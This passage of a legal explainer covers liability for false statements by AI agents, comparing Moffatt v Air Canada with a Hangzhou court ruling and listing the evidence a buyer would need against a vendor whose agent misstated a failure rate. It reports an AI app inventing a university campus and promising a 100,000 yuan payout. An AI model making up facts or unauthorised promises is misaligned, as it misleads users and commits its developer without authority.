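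A Chinese court reached a different result on different facts. In June 2025 a user asked a general AI app about a university, and the app invented a campus. It also promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and invited the user to sue, the lawyer Ivy Liang reports. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. The court held that an AI cannot make binding declarations of its own and that the developer had not authorised it to make any on the developer's behalf, Sixth Tone reports. The user could succeed only by proving fault and actual damage, according to the CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*.

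The two decisions are compatible because Air Canada's chatbot gave information about the airline's own fares on its own website, while the Chinese app made a mistake about a university its developer did not run. C's agent describing C's migrations is like Air Canada's chatbot. A general assistant that repeats C's figure in a summary is like the Chinese app, and its developer would probably not be liable if it had taken reasonable precautions.

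In the United States, the federal E-Sign Act of 2000 provides that a contract is not invalid merely because software helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the party being bound. The act does not define when an action is attributable. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller's factual statement about goods is a warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain, even when nobody uses the word "warranty". A database migration is mainly a service, so the organisation should not rely on this rule. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product, but only natural persons can claim under it, and purely financial losses are not covered.

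In any of these places, the organisation is in the strongest position if it writes C's answers into the contract as warranties. Otherwise, C's standard terms may state that the organisation relied on nothing outside the contract.

### The records a claimant needs

Moffatt won largely because of a screenshot. A&O Shearman expects evidence and causation to be central to disputes about AI. During the tender, the organisation can collect most of the evidence it would need for such a dispute.

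| What to prove | Moffatt's evidence | Evidence in the tender |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent stated | Screenshot of the answer | The original message and its signature |
| That the company is responsible | The chatbot was on the airline's website | C's registered key, and a clause accepting its agent's statements |
| That the statement was false | The airline's other web page and its emails | C's job logs, which the contract lets an auditor read |
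| Reliance | A flight booked the same day, and a refund application six days later | A dated scoring sheet showing how the 1% affected the choice |
| Loss | The fares paid, and the reduced fare quoted by telephone | Bills for downtime and repairs, and the rival bids |

C will hold some of the evidence, including records of which model version wrote the message and how C tested it. The contract should require C to keep these records. If a party fails to produce relevant evidence without a good explanation, a tribunal may assume that the evidence would have hurt its case. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted the figure Moffatt had heard on the telephone.

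Causation should be easy to prove if the scoring sheet shows that the organisation would otherwise have hired A. A's migration would have had a 98% chance of success, and the usual civil standard is only "more likely than not". If the sheet shows that the organisation chose C for its price and would have hired it whatever its failure rate, the false figure caused no loss and the claim for misrepresentation fails.
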